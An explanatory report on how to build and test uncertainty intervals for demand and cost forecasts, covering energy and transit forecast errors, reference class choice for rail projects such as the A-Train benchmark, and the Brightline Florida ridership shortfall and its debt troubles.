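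Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, propose using such a curve for future projections. They found that triangular distributions did even worse than normal ones, because a triangular distribution gives no probability to outcomes beyond its limits. Their work shows that the official ranges were too narrow, but it does not show whether the wider ones would have done better on new data. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, point out that the 1994 paper never assessed the calibration of its own intervals.

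### Fixing the intervals first

Kaack and colleagues ran the missing test on 18 quantities from the Annual Energy Outlook, including electricity sales, coal production and oil prices. They used data from 1985 to 2002 to set the width of the distributions, then scored them on 11 outlooks published between 2003 and 2014. The main comparison covered projections for one to eight years after each outlook's release. They tested four ways of putting a distribution around the official projection:

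| Centre | Source of the width | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection | Normal curve with the standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Official projection | Past errors, with their median removed | 4 |
| Official projection | Normal curve based on how much the quantity itself had changed over equal periods | 3 |
| Shifted by the median past error | Past errors as they stood | 2 |

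The best method for each quantity outperformed the official scenarios at the 95 percent confidence level in all 18 cases. The scenarios were easy to beat because the range from lowest to highest contained only 13.7 percent of outcomes on average. The agency doesn't design its scenarios as intervals, and each one usually changes only one or a few assumptions. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tried a more generous interpretation, using a normal curve whose standard deviation was the distance to the farther scenario. The best method still did significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

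The evidence is weaker than 18 wins out of 18 suggests. Oil, natural gas and coal prices each appear twice among the 18, once in current dollars and once adjusted for inflation. Each quantity had at most 11 outcomes at any given horizon, and only five at the longest. Successive outlooks also tend to be wrong in the same direction, but the significance test treated their scores as independent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

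The ranking also can't show that 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. Kaack and colleagues checked the calibration of their distributions but left the results out of the paper because the check was unsuitable for ranking the methods. Their study is good evidence that interval widths based on past errors beat the official scenarios, but weaker evidence about how often those intervals contain the outcome.

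### Why correcting for bias usually failed

In the energy test, shifting the projection by its past median error made it less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. The average direction of the errors had changed. For example, the agency overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them, so a correction based on the first period would have lowered later projections that were already too low.

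The agency's monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook shows a similar reversal. Agovic's master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (2026), found that forecasts of US crude oil production a year ahead were 8.7 percent too high on average up to July 2008 and 3.1 percent too low afterwards. The two errors largely cancelled out over the whole period, so the forecasts looked nearly unbiased.

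Railway forecasts, unlike the energy forecasts, have been too high for decades. The energy results are a reason not to correct for a bias that comes and goes, but they provide little evidence about correcting for one with a consistent direction and a plausible cause, such as project selection.

### Do other tests agree?

Agovic applied the same four methods to 17 quantities from 245 monthly outlooks, with horizons of one to 24 months. The raw distributions of past errors generally scored better than normal curves, the reverse of Kaack and colleagues' result. Normal curves also understated the chance of extreme price spikes.

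The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the thesis describes no separate test period. If it used the same errors to build and score the distributions, the raw distributions had an advantage, because no other distribution can get a better average score on a set of errors than the distribution of those errors itself. Normal curves smooth out random variation in a small sample, which can improve their scores on new data.

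*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* studied death rates in 23 countries and kept the data from 2016 to 2018 separate for testing. It compared 95 percent intervals based on the negative binomial, a standard distribution for counts, with two kinds based on past forecast errors.

| Method | Coverage, whole year | Interval score, whole year | Coverage, December to February | Interval score, December to February |
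|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 93% | 0.365 | 85% | 0.553 |
| Better error-based method | 91% | 0.346 | 89% | 0.467 |

Over the whole year, the better error-based intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes but had the lower (better) score, so they must have been narrower or missed by less. Their advantage was largest in winter. The other error-based method covered only 86 percent of the year's outcomes, which shows that using past errors does not guarantee the intended coverage.

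### Why projects are harder to test

An energy agency forecasts the same quantities every year and soon learns the outcomes. Sanchez writes in *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that the Energy Information Administration has evaluated its outlook every year since 1996, each time adding the latest projections and another year of data. Agovic had 4,347 forecasts of the oil price alone from the monthly outlooks. Many are for the same months, so they contain far less information than forecasts for 4,347 separate projects would, but nobody has a comparable set of forecasts for a railway, because it opens only once.

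A few projects can be enough to expose very bad intervals, but more are needed to detect smaller errors. If intervals meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contain only 80 percent, a test with a 5 percent significance level needs about 85 unrelated projects to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The A-Train's benchmark contains fewer railways than that, and some projects must also be set aside to build the intervals.

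Energy totals are also easier to forecast than demand for a single new railway line. The standard deviation of forecast errors for US petroleum consumption grew from 2 percent in the year of release to 12 percent eight years later, compared with 33 percent for first-year demand on the benchmark's railways. Energy forecasters start from current consumption, and countries aren't selected for having high forecasts, as projects may be. Success with energy forecasts therefore supports setting interval widths from past errors, but the widths for project forecasts have to come from the errors of past projects.

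### Reference classes against simulation

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate using the record of similar projects. Most of the comparisons with other methods concern costs. The results are generally favourable, but many of the tests are small or indirect:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016 and 2017 | One construction project, then 23 | More accurate than Monte Carlo simulation and than projections from spending and progress to date |
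| Park, 2021 | 107 road, rail and building projects in the UK and US | More accurate than Monte Carlo simulation |
| Bayram and Al-Jibouri, 2016 | 420 public buildings in Turkey | Most accurate before the design stage, but regression did better afterwards |
| Lordan-Perret and colleagues, 2023 | Decommissioning of nine US nuclear plants | Mixed: better at high confidence levels, sometimes worse at moderate ones |
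| Themsen, 2019 | One large Danish public project | No improvement in the cost estimates |
| Fridgeirsson, 2016 | 110 transport projects in Iceland | No clear reason to replace the existing method |

Park's comparison used a large sample, but its reference class forecasts were for British projects and its simulations were for American ones, so differences between the countries could explain the result. Batselier and Vanhoucke found an advantage for reference class forecasting only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

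Many of these studies test whether the adjusted estimate was closer to the final cost, which checks the centre of a forecast and not its width. That test is also easy to pass when most projects overrun. Rail projects cost about 40 percent more than estimated on average, so almost any increase in a typical estimate would bring it closer to the final cost. Lordan-Perret and colleagues' study is more directly relevant to intervals because it compares methods at different levels of confidence, but its nine plants are too few to establish whether wider intervals match outcomes better.

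The Icelandic study is an exception. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that the country's road authority had little to gain from correcting its forecasts because they were already fairly accurate. An agency should therefore check how accurate its own forecasts have been before it adopts a correction that worked elsewhere.

### How much evidence is there for demand?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether wider intervals match project demand better. None of the studies described here set demand intervals using one group of transport projects and then counted how many outcomes from another group fell inside them. Hoque came closest, with the largest databases and a complete method, but used the whole sample to estimate the published percentile lines, which left no projects to test them on.

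Hoque's results also suggest that an agency using only the errors from old road forecasts would probably make its new intervals too wide. For each year that a road forecast predates 2010, the fuller model lowers the 5th percentile by 0.7 percent of the forecast and raises the 95th by 0.3 percent. The interval for a forecast made in 2000 is therefore wider than the interval for one made in 2010 by 10 percent of the forecast.

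For the 39 transit forecasts made before 2000, 90 percent of outcomes were between 0.19 and 1.11 times the forecast. As a rough check, the next table applies three intervals to later forecasts: this one, the same interval moved up by 0.42 to remove the correction for bias, and a range of plus or minus 15 percent like the A-Train's. The table assumes that outcomes in each later group follow a normal curve with the group's average and a standard deviation that matches the width of its 90 percent range.

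| Interval for the actual-to-forecast ratio | Forecasts from 2000 to 2008: coverage | Score | Forecasts from 2008 to 2012: coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 15 percent: 0.85 to 1.15 | 30% | 3.8 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Widened only: 0.61 to 1.53 | 72% | 2.0 | 62% | 2.9 |
| Shifted and widened: 0.19 to 1.11 | 79% | 1.6 | 75% | 1.9 |

Widening the intervals alone more than doubles the coverage and cuts the score by almost half. Correcting for past bias helps further, unlike in most of the energy series, because transit forecasts stayed too high on average. But the bias had shrunk, so about 18 percent of the later projects would exceed the upper limit instead of the intended 5 percent, and coverage would still be well below 90 percent.

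The later groups contain only 30 and 22 projects, and the normal curve is an approximation. The check also uses information forecasters didn't have, since some lines forecast before 2000 had not yet opened when the later forecasts were made. A proper test would set each interval using only the lines whose ridership was known at the time of the forecast.

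## Which past projects make a fair comparison?

An interval based on past forecast errors depends on which completed projects the forecaster treats as comparable, and a sponsor and a lender can choose different projects in good faith. Both of the A-Train forecaster's objections to Flyvbjerg's benchmark, about private funding and uniqueness, concern this choice.

### Broad and narrow classes

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the problem with a publisher predicting a new book's sales. The publisher could compare it with all hardcover novels, with books on the same topic, or with books by the same author. Hardcover novels give the best estimate of how sales are distributed, but many have little in common with the new book. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's sales fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books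 on the same topic could be the best choice.

A class that is too broad can make the spread look larger than it is. Suppose metros carry on average 50 percent of their forecast passengers and tram lines 90 percent, and the actual-to-forecast ratios within each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows the result of pooling equal numbers of metros and tram lines.

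| Class | Mean ratio | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Shortfall of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metros | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% |
| Tram lines | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 1.15 | 0.4% |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 25% |

The pooled variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages:

0.15² + 0.20² = 0.25²

Almost two-thirds of the pooled variance comes from the difference between metros and trams, and a lender can eliminate that part of the variance by checking which of the two the project is. The pooled interval still contains 90 percent of the outcomes in each group, but the metros outside it all fall below its lower limit of 0.31. They make up 10 percent of metros, twice the share a lender would expect below the lower limit of a 90 percent interval.

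Splitting the class creates a different problem, because a small class gives a much poorer estimate of the worst outcomes than of the average. With 20 metros, the standard error of the average is only 0.03. But the lowest ratio in a sample of 20 could easily be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.34, while the true 5th percentile is 0.25. There is also a 36 percent chance that the sample contains no project from the worst 5 percent. If the class is narrowed to five metros that serve airports, that chance rises to 77 percent.

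One compromise is to take the average from the narrow class and the spread from both, measuring each project's distance from its own group's average. This works only if the groups have similar spreads, which isn't true of US heavy rail and streetcars, for example. Another compromise is to move the narrow class's average part of the way towards the broad one's. A standard formula gives the narrow class this weight:

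weight = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)

n is the number of projects in the narrow class, σ is the standard deviation within classes, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages of different classes. The narrow class gets more weight if it has many projects or if classes differ a lot.

Research on project costs shows the same trade-off. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but less reliable as the classes shrank. Other researchers keep a broad class and give more weight to the most similar projects. In one experiment, this produced better forecasts than regression models, but experts had to judge the similarity, so their biases could still affect the forecasts. *Planning for the planning fallacy* argues that corrections become too specific to be useful elsewhere, so that knowing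 the bias for single-span bridges won't help with double-span ones. It would help if the two kinds of bridge had similar percentage errors, but someone has to check whether they do.

### Are privately funded forecasts more accurate?

Among the 61 benchmark railways, forecasts overestimated ridership by more for privately funded projects than for public ones. The five private railways, all built since the mid-1990s, carried 30 percent of their forecast passengers on average, compared with 62 percent for the 56 public ones. Flyvbjerg made this comparison to test the A-Train forecaster's claim that forecasts had improved since the mid-1990s as more privately funded projects came to market. The claim was plausible because investors who stand to lose money have a reason to demand realistic forecasts.

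These figures contradict the forecaster's claim, but five private railways are too few to show how much worse private forecasts are. If the two groups have the same spread, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between their averages runs from 0.02 to 0.62. A sixth private railway that exactly met its forecast would raise the private average from 0.30 to 0.42.

The A-Train's own forecaster had produced two of the five private forecasts, but leaving those two out hardly changes the low average. The published figures imply that the other three railways averaged about 0.32, so the low average doesn't seem to reflect just one bad forecaster.

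The comparison also can't separate the effect of funding from the effect of date, because Flyvbjerg doesn't say when the public railways were built. Flyvbjerg reports only an average for the private railways, without a standard deviation, so the figures can't show whether private funding narrows the spread.

A lender could use the formula above to decide how far to adjust the benchmark for private funding. The standard deviation within the two groups is about 0.32. If the true averages of such groups typically differ with a standard deviation of 0.15, the five private railways get a weight of 52 percent, which lowers the expected ratio from 0.59 to 0.44 and gives an estimate of 6.2 million passengers. If the standard deviation between group averages is only 0.05, their weight is 11 percent and the estimate is 7.9 million. Two groups are not enough to estimate the standard deviation between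 group averages, so the lender has to assume a value and should state it.

### Is every project unique?

The forecaster also argued that the A-Train's unique characteristics made it wrong to compare it with other railways. Flyvbjerg agrees that projects have unique physical features and locations, but replies that prediction requires only statistical similarity. Railways in different places have tended to fall short of their forecasts, and nothing suggested that the A-Train would be an exception.

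This reply is sound if the unique features don't predict the size of the forecast error. A railway may cross a river that no other railway crosses, but this matters to a lender only if the crossing makes demand easier or harder to forecast. Flyvbjerg applies the same test when he argues that the A-Train's low-density surroundings and airport link made a large shortfall more likely than in the benchmark. If such features can raise the estimated risk, a sponsor must also be allowed to show that other features lower it.

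Flyvbjerg has since argued that believing a project is unique is itself harmful. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an overrun of 76 percent or more rose from 1 percent for projects rated one to 37 percent for those rated ten.

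The study provides little evidence about demand. The uniqueness ratings had no statistically significant link with benefits, for which only 38 projects had data, or with delays. Managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so a manager whose budget had doubled may have called the project unique to explain the overrun. The working paper acknowledges that it can't rule this out statistically, but considers it more likely that seeing a project as unique contributed to the overrun. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article on the same study, state more confidently that "the uniqueness bias was the cause of the overruns".

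The researchers also checked whether the projects were unique. For all 59 rated seven or higher, they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to installing a warehouse software package in the Czech Republic because nobody had used it there before, although the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

That manager had many past cases to learn from, but one earlier project would have been enough to pass the researchers' test. A single precedent may help a manager plan the work, but it can't show a lender how widely outcomes vary. The IT results also may not apply to railways. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that its cost risk was distinctively high.

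The objection is therefore partly right. Kahneman and Tversky themselves call many prediction problems "essentially unique" because little or no relevant record exists, and give the example of forecasting in the 1970s the world demand for nuclear energy in 2000. Cantarelli and colleagues quote the management researcher Graham Winch, who argues that very large projects are relatively unique and that forecasters need a way to measure how unique each one is.

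When no close comparison exists, a looser one can still set a minimum for the risk. In 2004, a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had yet done as a planned programme. Consultants had put the risk of an overrun below that of ordinary roads and railways. The official found this implausible and used the record of transport projects as a minimum, to be raised as evidence came in. An investor in a new kind of transport could use the spread of railway forecast errors in the same way, if there is good reason to think the new system is harder to forecast.

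### Do old errors apply to new forecasts?

If forecasting has improved, a reference class full of old projects will make new forecasts look worse than they are. The A-Train benchmark can't show whether forecasting has improved, because the railways added to Flyvbjerg's 2005 sample were not necessarily newer than the original ones. Without outliers, the mean ratio was 0.49 in the 2005 sample and 0.59 in the enlarged one, but Flyvbjerg excluded two outliers from the first and only one from the second. With all outliers included, the mean rose only from 0.61 to 0.63.

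US transit forecasts are a clearer example, since their average shortfall roughly halved after 2000. A forecaster who believes in such a trend could use only recent projects, but would have few of them. A less drastic option is to give older projects less weight.

Suppose a class has ten railways from each of four decades. Their average ratios, from the oldest decade to the latest, are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.30 within each decade. The table compares the typical error (root mean square) of three ways of estimating the average for the next railway. If the improvement is real, the true average is now 0.80. If it is due to chance, all four decades share the same true average.

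| Weights | Estimate | Typical error if the improvement is real | Typical error if it is chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 railways equal | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Weight halves with each earlier decade | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Latest ten railways only | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Halving the weights works about as well as using only the latest decade if the improvement is real, and almost as well as using every railway if it isn't. The cost is a smaller effective sample:

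effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With these weights, the 40 railways count as about 26. The forecaster should choose the weights before seeing how they change the result. Otherwise, a sponsor could pick the rate of decline that gives the most flattering average. The forecaster can still use all 40 railways to estimate the width of the forecast range if the spread hasn't changed over time.

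The most recent forecasts can also be a misleading sample. A ratio can be calculated only for railways that have opened, so a sample of forecasts from the past ten years covers only lines that were built quickly. If short construction times make forecasts more accurate, as some US evidence suggests, this sample will look more accurate than the full set of recent forecasts eventually will.

### Bias, error and complexity

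The disagreement over which projects to compare is part of a wider dispute about why forecasts go wrong. Flyvbjerg attributes both cost overruns and demand shortfalls mainly to optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the psychological explanation of cost overruns rests on flawed methods. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, these critics put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting. They also point out that estimators can be too pessimistic, and that teams produce the estimates for large projects, which may correct an individual's bias.

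Ika, Pinto and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Bias versus error* that both explanations contribute. Cantarelli and colleagues also criticise how some researchers infer motives. In one cost study, the researchers found no sign of optimism and concluded, without direct evidence, that misrepresentation must have been the cause.

The dispute over what forecasters were thinking matters less to a lender than its tone suggests, because the ratios of actual to forecast demand on past projects show how far off the forecasts were in any case.

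The cause of the bias matters more when deciding whether a class of past projects applies to a new proposal. For example, if the bias came only from the selection effect described in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), the class's average error would not apply to a proposal that nobody has yet compared with its rivals.

Part of the argument is about what counts as a forecasting error. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports the critics' distinction between "psycho-strategists", who blame bias and deception, and "evolutionists", who blame changes to a project between its conception and completion. For example, a railway planned with 20 stations might open with 15 and carry fewer passengers than forecast. The forecaster could fairly say that the forecast was for a different line. A lender who bears the risk of such changes should still include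 the railway in the comparison, because repayment depends on how many passengers actually travel. But a lender whose contract guarantees all 20 stations has a reason to leave it out.

### Data that outsiders can't check

Critics also object that Flyvbjerg's projects are not a representative sample. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply that they acknowledged this in 2002. They include every project with valid and reliable data, and expect that the missing projects performed worse.

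Two of their other arguments are weaker. They write that any sample size is sufficient once a result is statistically significant, provided the sampling was done properly. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't correct for missing projects. They also say that larger datasets have replicated the original results, but those datasets include the original projects, so some agreement was guaranteed.

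Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the data should ideally be public, but say that sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. So readers can't change the A-Train's reference class, for example by removing railways with a different fare system, to see whether the 80 percent would be different.

Some countries can avoid the sampling problem by recording every project. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) analyses Swedish cost estimates from 2004 to 2022 for all projects in the national investment plan. A similar record of demand forecasts would make clear which completed projects were missing, though a single country may have too few railways for estimating the worst outcomes.

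### Effects without causes

Cantarelli and colleagues observe that historical data show what happened on past projects but not why. A lender can learn from a benchmark that a quarter of railways fell at least 65 percent short of forecast, but not whether the cause was high fares, competing buses or planned homes that were never built.

A forecaster can set an interval without knowing what caused past shortfalls, just as a life insurer can use death rates without knowing what each customer will die of. But the causes matter when conditions change. If past shortfalls came mainly from competing buses, and a new law prevents buses from running alongside the railway, the old errors will overstate the risk, and someone who knows only the ratios can't tell. Knowing the causes also helps sponsors reduce the risk.

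Past ratios include the effects of many events that surprised forecasters at the time. This partly answers a related criticism, that past frequencies describe known risks but not true uncertainty, meaning events that nobody has thought of. But past ratios can't include an event worse than anything in the record, and Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss such extremes.

### When forecasters know the correction

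A correction can lose its value once sponsors expect it. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the example of contractors who underestimate costs by 20 percent because they know the client will add 25 percent. They estimate $80 million for a project that should cost $100 million, and the client's correction only brings the figure back to $100 million, so it no longer protects against the original bias.

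The same could happen with demand. If sponsors knew that a lender multiplied every railway forecast by 0.59, those who wanted the lender to arrive at 14.1 million passengers could submit a forecast of 23.9 million. If 8.3 million people then used the line, its ratio of actual to forecast demand would be 0.35. Adding the railway to the class would strengthen the correction for later projects, but this could happen only after the line had opened, perhaps a decade later. By then, sponsors might have raised their forecasts again.

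Cantarelli and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how strongly the expectation of a correction influences the original estimates. They recommend that one team make the estimate and another apply the correction. Flyvbjerg agrees that any method can be gamed and argues that better methods must be combined with better incentives. A lender can also look for signs that forecasters are adjusting to the correction, such as forecasts that jump after it becomes public even though population, fares and train frequency haven't changed.

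### How to report a reference class

Because the choice of class involves judgement, readers need enough information to challenge it. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend clear criteria based on comparable scale, context and governance, and ask how much the results would vary if different managers chose the class. A forecaster can answer part of that question by reporting five things:

1. The inclusion rule, written before anyone looks at the ratios. Flyvbjerg chose railways with technology and regulation comparable to the A-Train's, but did not define "comparable".
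2. The number of projects considered, rejected and used, and how many had a shortfall at least as large as the one that worries the lender.
3. Any outliers, the reason for excluding them, and the results with and without them.
4. The dates of the forecasts and openings, and any weights for age. Flyvbjerg gives no range of dates for the 62 railways.
5. The results under at least two alternative classes, preferably one broader and one narrower.

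The next table applies the last item to the A-Train, using Hoque's US data for the alternatives. The 136 transit projects include trams and bus lines, while the 15 heavy-rail projects are metros and similar railways.

| Reference class | Expected first-year passengers | Risk of a shortfall of 15% or more | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 railways (Flyvbjerg's benchmark) | 8.3 million | 80% | 2.1 million |
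| 136 US transit projects | 10.6 million | More than 50% | 2.5 million |
| 15 US heavy-rail projects | 7.3 million | At least 95% | 3.9 million |

Expected passenger numbers differ by more than 3 million between the two US classes, so the benchmark's 8.3 million is less certain than it looks. The sponsors put the risk of a 15 percent shortfall at 5 percent, but it is at least ten times as high in every class.

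## What does an understated risk of shortfall cost, and what can be done about it?

Suppose a railway expects revenue of 100 a year. Its operating costs are fixed at 40 and it owes its lenders 40 a year, which leaves 20 for its owners. If revenue falls by 10 percent, the owners lose half their income and the lenders lose nothing. If revenue falls by more than 20 percent, the railway can't pay its lenders in full. Any revenue above 100 goes to the owners, so lenders get no gains from high revenue to offset their losses from low revenue.

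The table shows the lenders' risk under the A-Train sponsors' standard deviation and under the record of the 61 benchmark railways. It assumes normal curves, revenue that moves in line with demand, and no cash reserves.

| Assumption | Average revenue | Standard deviation | Chance of missing a payment | Average share of debt payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' spread | 100 | 9.1 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
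| Benchmark's spread | 100 | 33 | 27% | 13% |
| Benchmark's spread and average | 59 | 33 | 74% | 51% |

In the second row, the forecast is right on average, but lenders still lose about an eighth of their money. A lender who trusted the sponsors' interval would charge an interest rate that covers a loss of 0.1 percent.

Lenders often measure their safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after operating costs, divided by the debt payments. Here it is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Because operating costs are fixed, a 20 percent fall in revenue cuts the cash by a third and lowers the ratio to 1.

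### Brightline's forecasts and the years they were for

Brightline Florida is a privately owned railway that opened between Miami and West Palm Beach in 2018 and reached Orlando in September 2023. Its bond documents and monthly reports let readers compare a series of forecasts with outcomes.

The first forecasts covered only the short southern line. A consultant predicted more than 1 million passengers for 2018, but the line carried about 579,000, although full service from Miami didn't start until May. According to the Miami Herald, Brightline then projected more than 2 million for 2019. Its *Annual Report* (2021) shows that it carried 1,012,804.

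Forecasts for the longer line started higher and fell as results came in. Skift (2023) reported that a September 2023 bond prospectus projected 7.9 million passengers for 2025. The Bond Buyer's *Private Brightline rail in Florida cuts its ridership forecast* reports that the company lowered its 2024 forecast by 21 percent to 5.5 million in December 2023, then to 4.9 million in March 2024. The company kept its 2026 projection at 8 million.

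| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast | Actual | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | More than 1 million | 0.58 million | Below 0.58 |
| 2019 | 2019 | More than 2 million | 1.01 million | Below 0.51 |
| September 2023 | 2025 | 7.9 million | 3.1 million | 0.39 |
| December 2023 | 2024 | 5.5 million | About 2.75 million | 0.50 |
| March 2024 | 2024 | 4.9 million | About 2.75 million | 0.56 |
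| March 2024 | 2026 | 8 million | About 3.5 million (annual rate) | 0.44 |

The forecast of 4.9 million is surprising because it was made after the year had begun. Brightline carried 236,263 passengers in January 2024, so to meet the forecast it needed an average of about 424,000 in each of the other 11 months, 80 percent more than in January. Multiplying January's figure by 12 would have given 2.8 million, close to the actual total.

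Commercial Observer's *Brightline’s Florida Ridership Falls Short, Adding Stress to $2.2B Debt Stack* compares the 2025 results, 3.1 million passengers and $214 million of revenue, with projections of 6.6 million and $697 million. It doesn't say which year the projections were for, but the passenger figure matches a 2018 share filing. According to the Miami Herald, that filing forecast that ridership would level off at 6.6 million a year in late 2023 or early 2024. Florida Politics' *Virgin Trains USA reveals more plan details in new prospectus* reports a similar projection from March 2019, of about 6.5 million for 2023.

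Revenue is harder to compare with a forecast. Orlando Attractions' *Virgin Trains Are Orlando Bound* mentions a projection of about $700 million in ticket revenue by late 2023 or early 2024, but it describes a service that would also reach Tampa, which Brightline doesn't yet serve. A safer comparison for 2025 comes from the rating agency S&P, which says Brightline originally forecast more than $500 million in ticket revenue for that year (WUSF, 2026). Brightline's total revenue was at most 43 percent of that forecast.

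The older documents assumed a ramp-up of about two years. The Orlando extension opened late, so its second full year, 2025, is a reasonable one to compare with the forecast of 6.6 million. The ratio of actual to forecast ridership is 0.47, which is ordinary among the 61 benchmark railways, whose median was 0.51. Brightline is a prominent failure, so it can't show how often railways fail, but an investor who knew the historical record would have had no reason to be surprised by its ridership.

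### The downside cases

The March 2024 bond documents included a more conservative forecast of 4 million passengers for 2024. This was 18 percent below the main forecast, a margin similar to the A-Train's 15 percent. Actual ridership was 30 percent below even the conservative forecast, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Private Rail Line Has $2.2 Billion Debt Cut to Junk* (2025).

The conservative case also tested only a slow start. Even if the company carried 4 million passengers in 2024, it still expected to reach the main forecast of 8 million in 2026. Investors needed to know what would happen if ridership never reached 8 million, which this case didn't cover.

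The credit-rating agency KBRA made its own forecast when it assessed about $2 billion of new Brightline bonds. KBRA (2024) expected 760,000 long-distance passengers that year, compared with the sponsor's 2.5 million. Its long-term ridership forecast, however, was only 20 percent below the sponsor's. More than three-quarters of the benchmark railways had a shortfall larger than 20 percent. On KBRA's assumptions, cash would average 3.8 times the debt payments, and the agency gave the bonds an investment-grade rating of BBB.

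The agency's forecasts of total ridership and revenue for 2024 were almost right, but only because its errors cancelled out. KBRA (2025) reports 2.7 million passengers against a forecast of 2.8 million, and revenue of $187.9 million against $189.8 million. Short-distance ridership was 44 percent below forecast, while long-distance ridership was more than double the forecast. Operating costs were 16 percent above forecast.

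The long-term assumptions did not hold up as well:

| Date | KBRA's rating | Average forecast coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | BBB | 3.8 |
| May 2025 | BBB, with a negative outlook | 2.5 |
| August 2025 | BB | 1.58 |
| February 2026 | CCC+ | Not given; default possible by January 2027 |

A coverage ratio of 3.8 means that cash could fall by 74 percent before the project missed a payment, if it fell equally in every year. Sixteen months later the margin was 37 percent, partly because of small changes in long-term assumptions. For example, KBRA (2025) lowered its assumed fare growth from 2.5 to 2 percent a year, which makes fares about 9 percent lower after 20 years. The ratio was also an average, so it did not show the margin in the early years, when the railway had the fewest passengers. By February 2026, KBRA (2026) expected the project to use up its reserves within a year.

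The bond market also priced in little risk. The Florida Development Finance Corporation's *Revenue Bonds (Brightline Florida Passenger Rail Project)* (2024) offered bonds due in 2047 in two versions with the same interest payments, one insured against default and yielding 4.5 percent, the other uninsured and yielding 5 percent. If investors expected to recover half their money after a default, the extra 0.5 percentage points would compensate them for roughly a 1 percent chance of default per year. This estimate is rough because the insurer could also fail and investors may value insured bonds for being easier to sell.

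### Demand, fares and debt

A shortage of seats partly limited Brightline's ridership. After the Orlando extension opened, the company reserved seats for long-distance passengers, who pay more, instead of selling them to short-distance passengers. *Brightline bond document revises forecast for 2024 as monthly delivery steadies* (Johnston, 2024) reports that about one train in three was at or near capacity. The company estimated that ten more coaches would have added 50,000 passengers in February 2024. Even if the coaches had added that many every month, ridership for the year would have been about 3.35 million, 32 percent below the March forecast.

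The last of the new coaches arrived in December 2025, so the 2026 figures are a better test of demand. Brightline carried 292,339 passengers in June 2026, 15 percent more than a year earlier (Brightline, 2026). In late 2024, it was still aiming for about 650,000 a month by 2026 (Brightline, 2024). So the shortage of seats explains some of the early shortfall, but not most of the gap that remains.

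Passengers also paid less than forecast. The March 2024 documents projected $695 million in ticket revenue from 8 million passengers in 2026, or $87 each. Funk and Chapman (2026), in *Brightline reworks debt in bankruptcy court*, cite an analyst's figures of about 3.5 million passengers and $240 million a year, or $69 each. The table separates the effect of fewer passengers from the effect of lower revenue per passenger.

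| | Passengers | Revenue per passenger | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection for 2026 | 8 million | $87 | $695 million |
| Only revenue per passenger falls short | 8 million | $69 | $549 million |
| Only ridership falls short | 3.5 million | $87 | $304 million |
| Actual, annual rate | 3.5 million | $69 | $240 million |

Low ridership caused most of the shortfall. Fares fell further short than the table suggests, because the $240 million is total revenue, while the projection covers only tickets. Ridership also depends on fares. If Brightline had charged more, it might have carried fewer passengers, so the ridership ratio alone understates how far demand fell below expectations. S&P had forecast that long-distance fares would rise 12 percent in 2025, but they fell 2.4 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *S&P Cuts Brightline Trains Florida Bonds by Two Notches to BB-* (2025).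 The agency later concluded that getting people out of their cars was harder than it had expected, according to WUSF's *Brightline cuts losses yet 'substantial doubt' remains it can avoid bankruptcy* (2026).

Debt made the shortfall more dangerous but was not the only reason for the losses. Lester, in *Is Brightline Florida Approaching a Red Signal?*, reports a 2025 operating loss of $127 million before interest and a net loss of $233 million, so interest and other non-operating items added about $106 million. WUSF puts the interest due in 2026 at $117 million. Even without debt, the company would have reported a loss in 2025, though operating losses normally include depreciation, which uses no cash. With the projected $695 million of revenue and the same costs, it would have made an operating profit of about $354 million.

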